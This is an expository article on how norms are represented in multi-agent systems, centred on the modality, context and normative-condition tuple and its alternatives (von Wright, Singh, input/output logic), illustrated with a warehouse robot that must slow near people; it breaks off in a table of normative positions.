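# How norms are represented in multi-agent systems: the modality, context and condition tuple and its alternatives

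## Norms, environment states and formulas

In computer science, a norm is a rule about what artificial agents must, must not or may do, which the agents are able to break. For example, a warehouse operator might want delivery robots to slow down near people. Before a program can follow that norm, or check whether others follow it, someone has to write it in a form the program can process. Researchers have proposed many forms, and a common one is the norm tuple, a short ordered list that records what kind of rule the norm is, when it applies and what it requires. Others include sentences of a special logic, sets of forbidden moves, and ordinary English. Most of these forms use the same few ideas about agents and the possible states of their world.

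An agent is a program or machine that acts without someone directing each step. In the usual definition, given by Wooldridge and Jennings in 1995, an agent has some control over its own actions (autonomy), responds to changes around it (reactivity), takes the initiative (proactiveness) and interacts with other agents (social ability). *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) still uses this definition for the software now entering buildings. A multi-agent system is a set of such agents in a shared environment. In an open system, agents come and go, and different people may have built them for conflicting purposes. In the buildings that Ghoroghi describes, one agent may act for the occupant and another for the owner, so their goals may differ.

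A normative multi-agent system is a multi-agent system with explicitly represented norms, which agents can follow or violate and a monitor can check. The definition in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) requires that agents can decide whether to follow the norms and that the system specifies how far agents may change them. *Norms in MAS* (Balke, da Costa Pereira, Dignum and colleagues, 2013) presents that definition alongside two others, one from the social sciences and one that treats norms as mechanisms for organising a system. The three definitions give norms different purposes, but all of them allow agents to break norms.

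The norms discussed here are regulative norms, which set out how agents should behave. Researchers also recognise constitutive norms, which create institutional facts by making one thing count as another, as when a banknote counts as money. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that learn under norms, observes that regulative norms are closer to what people ordinarily mean by "norm".

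### Why designers leave room for violation

A designer can either make violations of a norm impossible, which is called regimentation, or allow them and respond when they occur, which is called enforcement. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two ways to regiment a norm. The designer can build it into the agent's own decision making, so that the agent never chooses a violating action, or can work from outside the agent, by ignoring violating actions or undoing their effects. Under enforcement, the system detects violations and sanctions them, for example with a fine. Balke and colleagues illustrate the difference with public transport. On many trains a passenger can board without a ticket and risk an inspection, while a metro barrier keeps the same passenger off the platform. They add that even the barrier prevents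 violations only in most cases, since someone could break it.

Regimentation is attractive where a mistake could hurt someone. Ghoroghi proposes placing an independent checking program between the agents' decisions and a building's physical controls, so that commands that break the rules do not execute. This works even if the agents don't care about fines. However, the checker relies on a model of the building, and Ghoroghi concedes that calibration errors and drifting sensors will sometimes make it block or permit the wrong commands.

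The method fits prohibitions much better than obligations because a barrier can stop an action but, as Balke and colleagues point out, nothing similar can make an autonomous agent perform one. For example, a seller cannot force a buyer to pay and can only withhold the goods or refuse to deal with that buyer again.

Open systems raise a further difficulty because the operator did not write the agents. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007), in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, assume that an institution can neither see nor control the internal workings of the agents that join it, and so must rely on their observable behaviour. They pair rules that detect a violation with rules that oblige an enforcing agent to react. In one example, an agent that smokes where smoking is illegal loses 50 units of credit. This approach requires someone to observe the violation, just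 as a traffic authority must measure speeds to fine speeding drivers.

The norm itself may also be bad. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) gives the example of a 10 km road with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of €10,000, on which the designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes. The trip takes 40 minutes at the limit, so every car that obeys it misses this objective. If the designer had regimented the limit, making violations impossible, no car could ever meet the objective. With a fine, some cars may break the limit and meet it, and the designer can use the record of violations and outcomes to justify a revision, such as a limit of 20 km/h, a limit that applies only in heavy traffic, or a fine of €5.

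These cases also explain why designers write norms separately from the code that runs the agents. If the speed rule is built into each robot's driving routine, changing the rule means inspecting every routine again. Boella and colleagues add that a hard constraint leaves open what should happen after a violation, and that permissions do not seem to be constraints at all. Some systems still make norms impossible to violate. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) reports that ISLANDER, an early tool for specifying rule-governed environments for agents, does this. The approach works when the environment controls every move an agent can make, but not in a warehouse where people are walking around.

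### A warehouse robot and its sixteen states

Suppose a robot fetches goods in a warehouse with a single aisle. Its operator wants it to obey this norm: when a person is in the aisle with it, the robot must be slow.

A program needs a description of the warehouse to process the norm. The description is made up of atomic facts, or atoms, which are statements that are true or false at a given moment and contain no smaller statements. Four atoms are enough for the robot.

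| Atom | True when |
|---|---|
| aisle | the robot is in the aisle |
| person | someone is in the aisle |
| slow | the robot is moving slowly |
| carry | the robot is carrying a load |

An environment state is a complete description of the shared world at one moment. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) follows standard practice in automated planning and treats a state as the set of atoms that are true in it. An atom p holds in a state s exactly when p ∈ s, and is false otherwise. In the state {aisle, carry}, the robot is in the aisle with a load, nobody else is there, and the robot is not slow. Each of the four atoms (aisle, person, slow and carry) is either in the set or not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 states.

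"Complete" means complete with respect to the chosen atoms. These sixteen states don't distinguish a person walking towards the robot from one walking away, so a designer who cares about the difference has to add an atom for it. Each new atom doubles the number of states, and twenty atoms give more than a million. The practical reason for using formulas is to avoid listing that many states one by one.

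A propositional formula combines atoms with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). An example is carry ∧ ¬slow, "the robot is carrying a load and is not slow". When a formula φ is true in a state s, logicians say that s satisfies φ and write s ⊨ φ. A program can work out whether this holds by breaking the formula into its parts:

- s ⊨ p, for an atom p, exactly when p ∈ s
- s ⊨ ¬φ exactly when s does not satisfy φ
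- s ⊨ φ ∧ ψ exactly when s satisfies both φ and ψ
- s ⊨ φ ∨ ψ exactly when s satisfies at least one of them
- s ⊨ φ → ψ exactly when s does not satisfy φ, or satisfies ψ, or both

So {aisle, carry} ⊨ carry ∧ ¬slow, because carry is in the set and slow is not. The states {carry}, {person, carry} and {aisle, person, carry} also satisfy the formula, so it holds in four of the sixteen states.

A transition is a step from one state to the next. If the robot brakes in {aisle}, the next state is {aisle, slow}. Oren and Meneguzzi describe an action by its preconditions and by the atoms it adds and removes. When the preconditions hold in s, the new state is s′ = (s ∪ post⁺) \ post⁻, where post⁺ contains the added atoms and post⁻ the removed ones. Braking adds slow and removes nothing. Alechina, Dastani and Logan define a transition system as a triple (S, R, V), where S is the set of states, R ⊆ S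 × S is the set of possible transitions, and V assigns to each state the atoms true in it. The sixteen warehouse states form 256 ordered pairs, but the building's layout and the robot's mechanics make only some of these transitions possible.

A trace is a sequence of states, one after another, such as

{aisle} → {aisle, person} → {aisle, person, slow} → {aisle, slow}.

The robot drives down an empty aisle at normal speed, a person steps in, the robot brakes, and the person leaves. Read strictly, the operator's norm fails in the second state, when the person has just stepped in, although the robot has done nothing new and could hardly have braked sooner. Whether this should count as a violation depends on whether the norm concerns single states or how events unfold. Ways of writing norms differ on this point.

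The trace also shows the limits of regimentation. Regimenting a norm in a transition system means removing transitions. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025), a paper on the logic of changing multi-agent systems, redirects each prohibited transition back to the state it started from, so that the attempted move has no effect. For a sanctioning norm, it copies states and sets atoms such as "fine" to true in the copies. A speed governor on the robot could remove the transition from {aisle, person, slow} to {aisle, person}, in which the robot accelerates beside someone, but no governor can remove the transition from {aisle} to {aisle, person}, because a person causes it by entering the aisle. The operator would have to lock the aisle or make the robot move slowly even when the aisle is empty.

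### Deontic logic

The formulas above describe how things are. The formula carry → slow is true in every state where the robot has no load, but its truth does not oblige the robot to do anything. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its modern form goes back to a 1951 article by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. It typically adds operators to ordinary formulas. For example, O slow means that the robot ought to be slow, and it can be true when slow is false. Jones and Sergot (1995), in *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, argue that some version of deontic logic is necessary whenever the difference between the ideal and the actual has to be made explicit. Their example is the library regulations at Imperial College. In any library, a book may be due back and still be missing from the shelf. Norm tuples use the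 vocabulary of obligation, prohibition and permission, but they need not come with a full deontic logic, which has well-known paradoxes.

### What a norm representation is for

The most obvious use is to tell agents what others expect of them. According to *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024), an agent must then be able to recognise a new norm, recognise which actions it affects, reason about it, and decide whether to comply. For example, a robot from another manufacturer that arrives in the warehouse has to work out that the speed norm affects braking and accelerating but not lifting boxes.

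A monitor compares what happens with the norms in force and reports violations, so it needs conditions it can evaluate using the available sensors. If no sensor detects people in the aisle, the speed norm may be impossible to enforce, even if it is clear.

Designers also want to find faults in a set of norms before any agent acts on it. Alechina and colleagues describe a legislator drafting traffic rules for a city, who might ask whether the rules ever require a driver to grant and deny the right of way at the same time, or whether they leave motorcycles without a speed limit. Suppose the warehouse operator adds that a loaded robot must never be slow. The new rule conflicts with the old one whenever a loaded robot is in the aisle with a person, since no speed satisfies both. Checking for logical contradiction does not settle every case. Alechina and colleagues consider one rule that forbids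 crossing a red light and another that forbids it but lets a driver make up for the violation by paying a fine, and they leave open whether the two conflict. Richer languages can express more of these distinctions, but Alechina, Dastani and Logan note that verifying a system against norms becomes harder as the norms become more expressive.

When planning, an agent that can evaluate a norm on states it has not yet reached can compare a slow trip through an occupied aisle with a longer route around it. Because norms are soft constraints, the agent can also consider whether a violation is worth its likely consequences, whereas a planner with only hard constraints would discard any route that violates a norm.

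A newcomer to a community is not always told its norms. Oren and Meneguzzi give limited bandwidth, the lack of a shared vocabulary and unwritten norms as possible reasons. The newcomer then has to learn the norms from how others behave. Many earlier methods relied on watching for sanctions, which works poorly in a society where nearly everyone complies. Oren and Meneguzzi instead compare what agents do with the other plans that would have reached the same goals, and look for tasks and states that the agents always avoid or always include. *NormGym* (2026), a simulated grid world, places a newcomer in a community with a hidden norm, drawn from a stock of 50: 12 on access to places, 11 on how or when an agent may act, 16 on coordination with others and 11 on allocation. The norms are synthetic, so a model is less likely to succeed by recalling customs from its training.

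The choice of representation also determines how many candidate norms a learner has to choose from. The sixteen warehouse states have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 subsets, and each could be the set of states in which a norm applies. A more restrictive representation shortens the search, but it can also exclude the norm that the community follows.

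## The three-part norm tuple

The norm tuple stores a norm as an ordered list, ⟨M, γ, ν⟩. M is the modality, which makes the norm an obligation (O), a prohibition (F, for "forbidden") or a permission (P). The Greek letter γ (gamma) stands for the context condition, a formula that picks out the states in which the norm applies. ν (nu) stands for the normative condition, a formula for what must, must not or may hold in those states. The warehouse operator's norm, that the robot must be slow when a person is in the aisle with it, becomes

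⟨O, aisle ∧ person, slow⟩.

The order of the parts matters, because swapping the two conditions would oblige a slow robot to be in the aisle with someone. Keeping the parts separate also makes a norm easier to revise. For example, Dell'Anna and colleagues considered repairing their 15 km/h speed limit by raising it to 20 km/h, which changes ν, or by restricting it to heavy traffic, which changes γ.

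### Von Wright's norm-kernel

Von Wright, the founder of modern deontic logic, described nearly the same three parts in his book *Norm and Action* (1963). Its chapter *The Analysis of Norms* deals with prescriptions, which are norms that someone issues to someone else, such as orders and laws. Von Wright finds six components in a prescription, and three of them make up what he calls the norm-kernel:

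- the character, which makes the norm a matter of "ought", "may" or "must not"
- the content, which is what people ought to, may or must not do
- the condition of application, which must hold for the norm to apply

The other components are the authority that issues the prescription, the subjects who receive it and the occasions for which it is meant. In the warehouse, the operator is the authority and the robot is the subject. Von Wright leaves these three out of the kernel because they seem to belong only to prescriptions, while other types of norm also have a kernel. A moral principle, for example, may have no authority. The formal logic that begins in the chapter *Deontic Logic: Categorical Norms* covers only kernels, and von Wright thought later research should remove this limitation.

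The three-part tuple has no slot for the subjects of a norm. An operator who wants a speed norm to bind forklifts but not cleaning robots has to write the difference into γ or use a longer tuple. Von Wright separates subjects from conditions. He treats "Children under 12 must not work the lift" as a rule for a restricted class of subjects, rather than a rule for everyone on condition that they are under 12, and keeps the word "condition" for contingencies such as rain.

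Von Wright also divides norms into categorical and hypothetical ones. A categorical norm applies whenever there is an opportunity to do what it prescribes. For example, an order to shut a window applies when the window is open, which needn't be stated because it follows from the content. A hypothetical norm has a further condition that the speaker has to state, as in an order to shut the window if it starts raining. The next chapter, *Deontic Logic: Hypothetical Norms*, treats categorical norms as a limiting case of hypothetical ones, in which the further condition is true whatever happens. Tuples can represent this case with the symbol ⊤, which stands for a formula true in every state. Thus ⟨O, ⊤, slow⟩ obliges the robot to be slow at all times. Von Wright proves that what is obligatory unconditionally is also obligatory in any particular circumstances, and a robot that obeys ⟨O, ⊤, slow⟩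 also obeys the operator's norm.

The remaining difference is that the content of a von Wright norm is an action, whereas ν describes a state. Von Wright reads the sign "Smoking prohibited" as requiring smokers to stop and everyone else not to start. A similar translation of the operator's norm requires a fast robot beside a person to brake and a slow one not to accelerate.

### The tuple in multi-agent research

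Oren and Meneguzzi describe the modality, the context condition and the normative condition as the usual elements of a norm tuple, although their own notation for the two conditions is different. They note that both conditions are normally logic formulas about the environment state. They cite a 2006 paper by Aldewereld and colleagues and a 2008 paper by Oren and others. Both papers use longer formats, so the three-part tuple is best understood as the core those formats share.

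In their fuller paper of 2007, Aldewereld and colleagues use the same notation as Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*. A norm consists of OBLIGED, PERMITTED or FORBIDDEN, an agent, and an action or state. It can also include a deadline and a condition, which follows the word IF. One of their examples obliges a buyer at an auction to pay the seller if the buyer has won an item. Here M is O, γ is that the buyer has won, and ν is that the buyer pays.

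*Towards a Formalisation of Electronic Contracting Environments* (Oren, Panagiotidi and colleagues, 2008) represents each contract clause as a tuple of type, activation condition, normative condition, expiration condition and target. The activation condition resembles γ, except that the norm can stay in force after the activation condition stops holding.

*Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* (Singh, 2012) starts from a project in which research institutions share ocean instruments. It gives each norm a subject, an object (the party towards whom the subject has the norm), a context, an antecedent and a consequent.

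| Source | M | γ | ν | Further parts include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Wright | character | condition of application | content | authority, subject, occasion |
| Aldewereld and colleagues | OBLIGED, PERMITTED or FORBIDDEN | condition after IF | action or state | agent, deadline, sanction |
| Oren and colleagues | type | activation condition | normative condition | expiration condition, target |
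| Dell'Anna and colleagues | O or F | condition | formula after O or F | deadline, sanction |
| Singh | norm type | antecedent | consequent | subject, object, context |

### Testing a state for violations

A state s is a violation of

- ⟨O, γ, ν⟩ exactly when s ⊨ γ ∧ ¬ν
- ⟨F, γ, ν⟩ exactly when s ⊨ γ ∧ ν
- ⟨P, γ, ν⟩ never

A program can apply this test with the ordinary rules for ∧ and ¬. For the operator's norm, the context condition aisle ∧ person fixes two of the four atoms and leaves slow and carry free, so the norm applies in 2² = 4 of the 16 states. The robot violates the norm in {aisle, person} and {aisle, person, carry}, and complies with it in {aisle, person, slow} and {aisle, person, slow, carry}. In the other twelve states, it neither complies with the norm nor violates it.

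Singh agrees with the test above on commitments and prohibitions but differs on authorisations. Suppose the owner of an instrument authorises a colleague to use it between 7 and 9 in the evening. For Singh, using it at 10 is a violation, because the consequent is true while the antecedent is false. Under the test above, the permission alone does not make any act a violation, so the owner would need a separate prohibition for the other hours.

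The test assumes a complete state. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* gives a version for a knowledge base, the set of statements from which an agent draws conclusions. An agent violates a conditional obligation if the knowledge base entails the condition but does not entail what the norm requires. It violates a prohibition if the knowledge base entails the forbidden thing. Suppose the robot is beside a person and its speed sensor fails, so the knowledge base entails neither slow nor ¬slow. The robot then violates an obligation to be slow but not a prohibition on being ¬slow, although the two norms have the same violations in complete states.

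The test also leaves the robot no time to brake when a person steps into the aisle. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues consider instant compliance impractical and count a violation only after a reaction time, which depends on the application. They also warn that some conditions are hard to check. For example, one of their norms obliges the administrator of a police register to correct incorrect data. The system cannot identify these data by itself, so a person has to evaluate γ.

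Aldewereld and colleagues turn norms into violation rules for electronic institutions, where agents act by sending messages. In the simplified version below, i is a message, uttered(i) means an agent has sent it, and ⊥ marks a violation.

| Norm | Violation rule |
|---|---|
| FORBIDDEN(i) | uttered(i) → ⊥ |
| OBLIGED(i IF C) | C ∧ ¬uttered(i) → ⊥ |
| FORBIDDEN(i IF C) | C ∧ uttered(i) → ⊥ |
| OBLIGED(i BEFORE D) | no utterance of i at any time T < D → ⊥ |
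| OBLIGED(i AFTER D) | no utterance of i at any time T > D → ⊥ |
| FORBIDDEN(i BEFORE D) | an utterance of i at some time T < D → ⊥ |
| FORBIDDEN(i AFTER D) | an utterance of i at some time T > D → ⊥ |

The two rules with IF are the test for obligations and prohibitions, with C as γ and uttered(i) as ν. The arrow means that the institution adds a violation mark to its records, so a violation does not make the records contradictory. Read literally, the deadline rule for OBLIGED(i BEFORE D) produces a violation as soon as the institution opens, because nobody has sent i yet. A monitor therefore has to wait for D to pass. Aldewereld and colleagues point out that nobody can violate an obligation to send a message after D unless there is a second deadline, such as the closing of the institution.

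They leave permissions out of the table because agents cannot violate them. They also leave out unconditional obligations, arguing that an agent would have to send the same message constantly. This reason holds only when the norm requires an action. For example, ⟨O, ⊤, slow⟩ is a sensible norm for a robot, and eight of the sixteen states violate it. Von Wright's categorical orders avoid the problem differently, since an order to open a window does not apply when the window is already open.

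The same rule format covers a framework by López y López and Luck, in which every norm must have an addressee, a context and a goal. In that framework, a norm is violated when its context holds, no exception applies, and its goal is not satisfied.

### Context conditions and the ability to act

In the planning model that Oren and Meneguzzi use, attempting an action leaves the state unchanged if the action's preconditions are false. γ differs from a precondition because it determines when a norm applies rather than what an agent can do. Suppose the robot's brakes fail beside a person. The precondition for braking is false, but aisle ∧ person is true and slow is false, so the test detects a violation that the robot cannot end by braking.

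The operator could excuse the robot by adding an atom to γ, as in ⟨O, aisle ∧ person ∧ brakes, slow⟩. But then a robot with neglected brakes would never violate the norm, however fast it drove past people. It seems better to record the violation and decide separately who is to blame.

Von Wright includes the opportunity to act in the condition of application. Under his analysis, an order to slow down when a person is in the aisle would apply only in {aisle, person} and {aisle, person, carry}, because a robot that is already slow has no opportunity to slow down. The tuple applies in four states and is violated in these two.

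When a designer translates an order into a tuple, the choice of whether to include the opportunity for action in the context γ also affects what follows from the norm. Von Wright denies that an order to open a window and shut a door entails an order to open the window. The combined order applies only when the window is closed and the door is open, so it requires nothing of someone who finds the door already shut. The tuple ⟨O, ⊤, window-open ∧ door-shut⟩ lacks this restriction. Every state with a closed window violates it, whether the door is open or shut, so anyone who obeys it also obeys ⟨O, ⊤, window-open⟩.

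### Context as an organisation

"Context" has another common meaning in this literature. For Singh, the context of a norm is the organisation within which it arises and to which members can complain about violations. The antecedent is a separate part and corresponds to γ. For example, an organisation for sharing instruments may forbid its members to share a borrowed instrument with outsiders. The context is the organisation, and the antecedent includes the recipient being an outsider. Singh's course slides *Social Computing and Decentralized AI* (2025) still list the two separately.

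Even a paper by Oren and colleagues that Oren and Meneguzzi cite for the usual tuple uses "context" differently. In that paper, the context of a contract includes the shared vocabulary that defines its terms and the regulations that bind the parties. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) uses "context" for the set of facts that norms respond to, which is closer to the environment state than to γ.

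The organisational sense matters when, for example, the operator's robot makes a delivery to a neighbouring company and meets a person in an aisle there. If the atoms aisle and person cover any aisle, γ is true, but it is unclear whether the operator's norm is valid in someone else's building. Adding an atom for being on the operator's premises would exempt the robot elsewhere, which is wrong if the operator wants its robots to be slow near people everywhere. In Singh's account, an organisation's members likewise remain subject to its norms when they act outside it, so a reader of a dataset can break a prohibition by publishing the data on an external website.

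An atom for membership, such as "belongs to the operator", would be enough to identify violations correctly, but it would not specify who may change the norm or hear a complaint about it. Singh gives the organisation its own slot to answer those questions.

### Context conditions and if-then sentences

The formula (aisle ∧ person) → slow is false in exactly the two states that violate the operator's norm, but the norm is not itself an ordinary if-then sentence with γ as its antecedent. When the robot speeds past someone in the aisle, the formula is wrong about the warehouse, while the norm remains in force and can still be good. Von Wright holds that prescriptions are neither true nor false, and *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* calls it meaningless to describe norms in those terms.

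The formula is true in fourteen of the sixteen states, including the twelve where the norm does not apply. Suppose a robot spends equal time in each state. A monitor that measures how often the formula is true would report 87.5% compliance, while one that checks only the four states where the norm applies would report 50%.

In ordinary logic, (aisle ∧ person) → slow is equivalent to its contrapositive, ¬slow → ¬(aisle ∧ person). The corresponding norms are violated in the same two states but give the robot different goals. ⟨O, aisle ∧ person, slow⟩ applies when the robot meets someone in the aisle, and the goal is to be slow. ⟨O, ¬slow, ¬(aisle ∧ person)⟩ applies in the eight states where the robot is not slow, and the goal is that the robot and a person are not both in the aisle. The robot could achieve this by speeding out of the aisle. A monitor that only records violations cannot distinguish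 the two norms, but a planner that uses ν as a goal may choose very different routes for each.

Input/output logic, which the logicians David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, represents a conditional norm as an ordered pair (a, x) rather than as an if-then sentence. Here a describes a situation and x is what ought to hold in it. The facts are the input, and the resulting obligations are the output. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025), which translates such logics into a standard problem for automated solvers, warns that the pair resembles an implication but behaves differently. Given only the fact ¬slow, the pair (aisle ∧ person, slow) produces no new obligation, because aisle ∧ person does not follow from that fact. Facts also do not normally become obligations. If a person is in the aisle, it does not become obligatory for someone to be there unless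 the designer chooses a "throughput" version of the logic, which copies the input to the output.

Putting O in front of an if-then sentence also causes trouble. Von Wright's earlier system used O(A → B) to express that doing A commits someone to doing B, but in that system a ban on A makes O(A → B) true for any B. If robots must not carry glass, for example, a robot that carries it anyway is committed to speeding, and also to stopping. *Deontic Logic: Hypothetical Norms* rejects this way of expressing commitment and writes hypothetical norms with a stroke instead of an arrow, as O(action / condition). A program that stores norms as tuples avoids these odd commitments as long as it applies only the norms it was given. They can return if it also derives new norms by treating ⟨O, γ, ν⟩ and ⟨O, ⊤, γ → ν⟩ as interchangeable.

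## The modality: obligation, prohibition and permission

The modality determines how a program uses the other two elements of the tuple. The pair (aisle ∧ person, slow) doesn't specify whether the robot must, must not or may be slow when someone is in the aisle with it. The symbol O means that it must, F that it must not and P that it may, but a program that only looks for violations does not need all three.

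### Prohibitions as negative obligations

The prohibition ⟨F, γ, ν⟩ and the obligation ⟨O, γ, ¬ν⟩ have the same violations. A state violates the prohibition when it satisfies γ ∧ ν, and it violates the obligation when it satisfies γ ∧ ¬¬ν, which is equivalent to γ ∧ ν.

Von Wright notes in *The Analysis of Norms* that, in ordinary language, what ought to be done must not be left undone, so he uses one symbol, O, for both commands and prohibitions. One of his examples, "Close the window or leave the door open", is equivalent to a ban on leaving the window open and closing the door, and he thinks it does not matter whether we call it a command or a prohibition. Some tuple formats also leave out prohibition (F). Oren and colleagues allow only obligations and permissions in their contracts, and suggest treating a prohibition as an obligation with a negated goal.

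Leaving out F can cause mistakes when norms have deadlines. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), an agent complies with an obligation by performing an action before the deadline, and with a prohibition by not performing it before then. Suppose the operator forbids the robot to be ¬slow before noon. Rewriting this as an obligation to be slow before noon, under the same definition of compliance, changes the norm. A robot that moves fast all morning except for one slow period would comply with the obligation but violate the prohibition.

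The designer can avoid this by distinguishing obligations to achieve something from obligations to maintain it. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) has only obligation and permission, but includes maintenance obligations, whose effect must last throughout the period. An obligation to stay slow until noon is equivalent to the original prohibition. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) keeps both obligation and prohibition, and finds prohibition easier to define. Its definition of obligation needs a deadline, at which a violation occurs if the agent has not acted.

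Attaching a sanction to a prohibition does not require a separate operator F. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) formalises an Australian law that bans credit activities without a licence. It represents the ban as an obligation not to engage in credit activity and attaches the civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units to that obligation. The best reason to keep F is probably readability, since "Smoking prohibited" is easier to check against a rulebook than an obligation with a negation inside it. A program can store both forms and convert one into the other when it looks for violations.

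### Permission

No state violates a permission, so it is less obvious what a program gains by storing one, and in some cases it gains nothing. If the operator has no norm about carrying loads, the robot may carry them because nothing forbids it. Von Wright calls this weak permission and says that weak permissions are not norms. A program can establish a weak permission by checking that no existing norm prohibits the action.

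In von Wright's terms, an act is weakly permitted if it is not forbidden, and strongly permitted if the authority has also made it subject to a norm. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) illustrates the difference with rules about pets. One rule allows people to have a cat or not, so keeping a cat is strongly permitted. No rule mentions bobcats, so keeping one is only weakly permitted.

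Von Wright came to reject his earlier view that all permission is the absence of prohibition, partly because nobody can list all possible acts in advance. Before people discovered how to make alcohol, for example, no lawmaker could have considered whether to allow getting drunk. An authority can still adopt a general rule that whatever it has not forbidden is permitted. The reverse rule, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, can be impossible to obey. If the operator has said nothing about speed in an empty aisle, this rule would forbid the robot both to be slow there and not to be slow. Von Wright notes that a weaker rule, which forbids only doing unpermitted acts, avoids the problem because agents can always comply by refraining.

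Strong permissions are most useful as exceptions. In the Australian example, Governatori and colleagues add a rule that permits anyone with a licence to engage in credit activity, and they make it stronger than the ban. A licensed lender is therefore subject to neither the prohibition nor its penalty. They also explain why an obligation cannot serve as the exception. Suppose one norm forbids U-turns at traffic lights, and a stronger one obliges drivers to make a U-turn at junctions with a "U-turn permitted" sign. Every driver at such a junction would then have to turn round.

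The warehouse operator could make an exception for loaded robots with ⟨P, aisle ∧ person ∧ carry, ¬slow⟩. If this permission prevails over the speed norm, {aisle, person, carry} is no longer a violation and only {aisle, person} remains one. The operator could get the same result without a permission by changing the speed norm to ⟨O, aisle ∧ person ∧ ¬carry, slow⟩. A separate permission is easier to withdraw, and someone other than the author of the original norm can issue it. However, the three-part tuple doesn't record which norm prevails, so the program must store that elsewhere.

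A permission can also limit future prohibitions. Governatori and colleagues describe this idea, called dynamic permission, using the pairs of input/output logic. Let G be the set of obligations and P the set of explicit permissions. Then x is dynamically permitted in situation a if adding the obligation (a, ¬x) to G would make it possible to derive (c, ¬d) for some permission (c, d) in P. Forbidding x in a would therefore also forbid something explicitly permitted. If the operator has explicitly permitted robots to carry loads in the aisle, a new manager cannot ban carrying everywhere without contradicting that permission.

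Permissions can protect agents from interference too. For von Wright, the weakest strong permission is a toleration, in which the authority declares that it will not interfere. The permission becomes a right if the authority also forbids others to prevent the act, and a claim if it commands others to make the act possible. He gives the example of a constitutional right to work. Unless this right is a claim, it is arguably empty for someone with no job offer. Permissions can also govern who imposes penalties. In Oren and colleagues' car-repair contract, one clause permits an insurance broker to demand a penalty from a garage that misses its deadline.

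Much of this can be rewritten in terms of obligations and prohibitions, but von Wright left open whether all of it can. He was attracted to defining permission as a prohibition on interference, but did not know how to answer certain objections, so he kept P as a separate symbol. Governatori and colleagues report that other theorists have doubted whether strong permission is distinctive. Alchourrón and Bulygin argued that permission has only one prescriptive sense, and that "weak" and "strong" merely describe how a permission arises within a system of norms. For a designer, the choice of whether to represent permission separately depends mostly on whether the norms will change. In a fixed set of norms, exceptions can go into the context conditions, but this is harder when several people issue and revise norms.

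Even a strong permission can be ambiguous when several agents affect the outcome. Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, imagines a factory that may discharge any amount of a pollutant into a river as long as the fish survive. Another factory discharges up to 60 g a day, and the fish die if the total exceeds 100 g. The first factory may discharge up to 100 g if the permission covers every amount that leaves the fish a chance of survival, but only up to 40 g if the amount must ensure their survival. A tuple with "the fish survive" as ν does not distinguish these readings.

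### Singh's directed norms

Singh uses a larger set of five norm types, and each norm is directed from a subject to an object. The table lists the types and the conditions under which each is violated when it ends. The antecedent takes the place of γ, and the consequent takes the place of ν.

| Type | Meaning | Violated if |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | the subject will bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds | the antecedent is true and the consequent false |
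| Authorisation | the subject may bring about the consequent when the antecedent holds | the antecedent is false and the consequent true |
| Prohibition | the subject must not bring about the consequent when the antecedent holds | both are true |
| Sanction | the object will punish the subject with the consequent if the antecedent holds | never |
| Power | the subject can bring about the consequent at will when the antecedent holds | the antecedent is true and an attempt fails |

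Singh writes a commitment as C(subject, object, organisation, antecedent, consequent). The speed norm could become

C(robot, worker, warehouse, aisle ∧ person, slow).

This records who the robot owes its caution to, which the three-part tuple does not. In Singh's system, the party that benefits from a norm can release the other party from it, so if the worker is the object, a worker in a hurry could let the robot drive fast. An operator who does not want this could name the safety department as the object instead.

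Singh also uses authorisations and prohibitions differently. He applies authorisations to interactions inside an organisation's software, which can block everything unauthorised. Prohibitions apply to conduct outside the software, which it cannot prevent, so every prohibition needs a sanction.

Powers differ most from obligation, prohibition and permission. The idea comes from the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who thought that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) describes a power as an ability to change an agent's normative positions, such as its duties and rights. An agent can have a power without having permission to use it. Singh gives the example of a system administrator who can admit new members by creating accounts, but must not do so without approval from the membership department. If the administrator creates an account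 without approval, it still works, although the organisation may later revoke it and punish the administrator.

Powers also differ from practical abilities. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a broker instructed to sell an owner's goods. If the broker goes bankrupt, the power to sell ends, but the broker can still physically hand the goods to a buyer. If a creditor then seizes the goods, the broker still has a duty to sell them but no way to do it. Marino and colleagues say that computational frameworks under active development still focus on obligations and permissions, and argue for modelling powers separately so that designers can find such mismatches in advance.

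### Normative positions

*Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* (Odelstad and Boman, 2018) represents a norm as a pair ⟨p, q⟩. The ground p describes a situation, and the consequence q gives an agent's normative position in it. The pair has no separate slot for the modality because q contains it.

The positions come from work by the philosophers Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl. Given a condition d, an agent can see to it that d is true, see to it that d is false, or do neither, which counts as being passive. A position specifies which of these three the agent may do. Permitting or forbidding each option gives eight combinations, but forbidding all three is logically impossible. Odelstad and Boman specify which acts each of the remaining seven positions prohibits.

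| Position | May make d true | May be passive | May make d false | Prohibited acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | yes | yes | yes | none |
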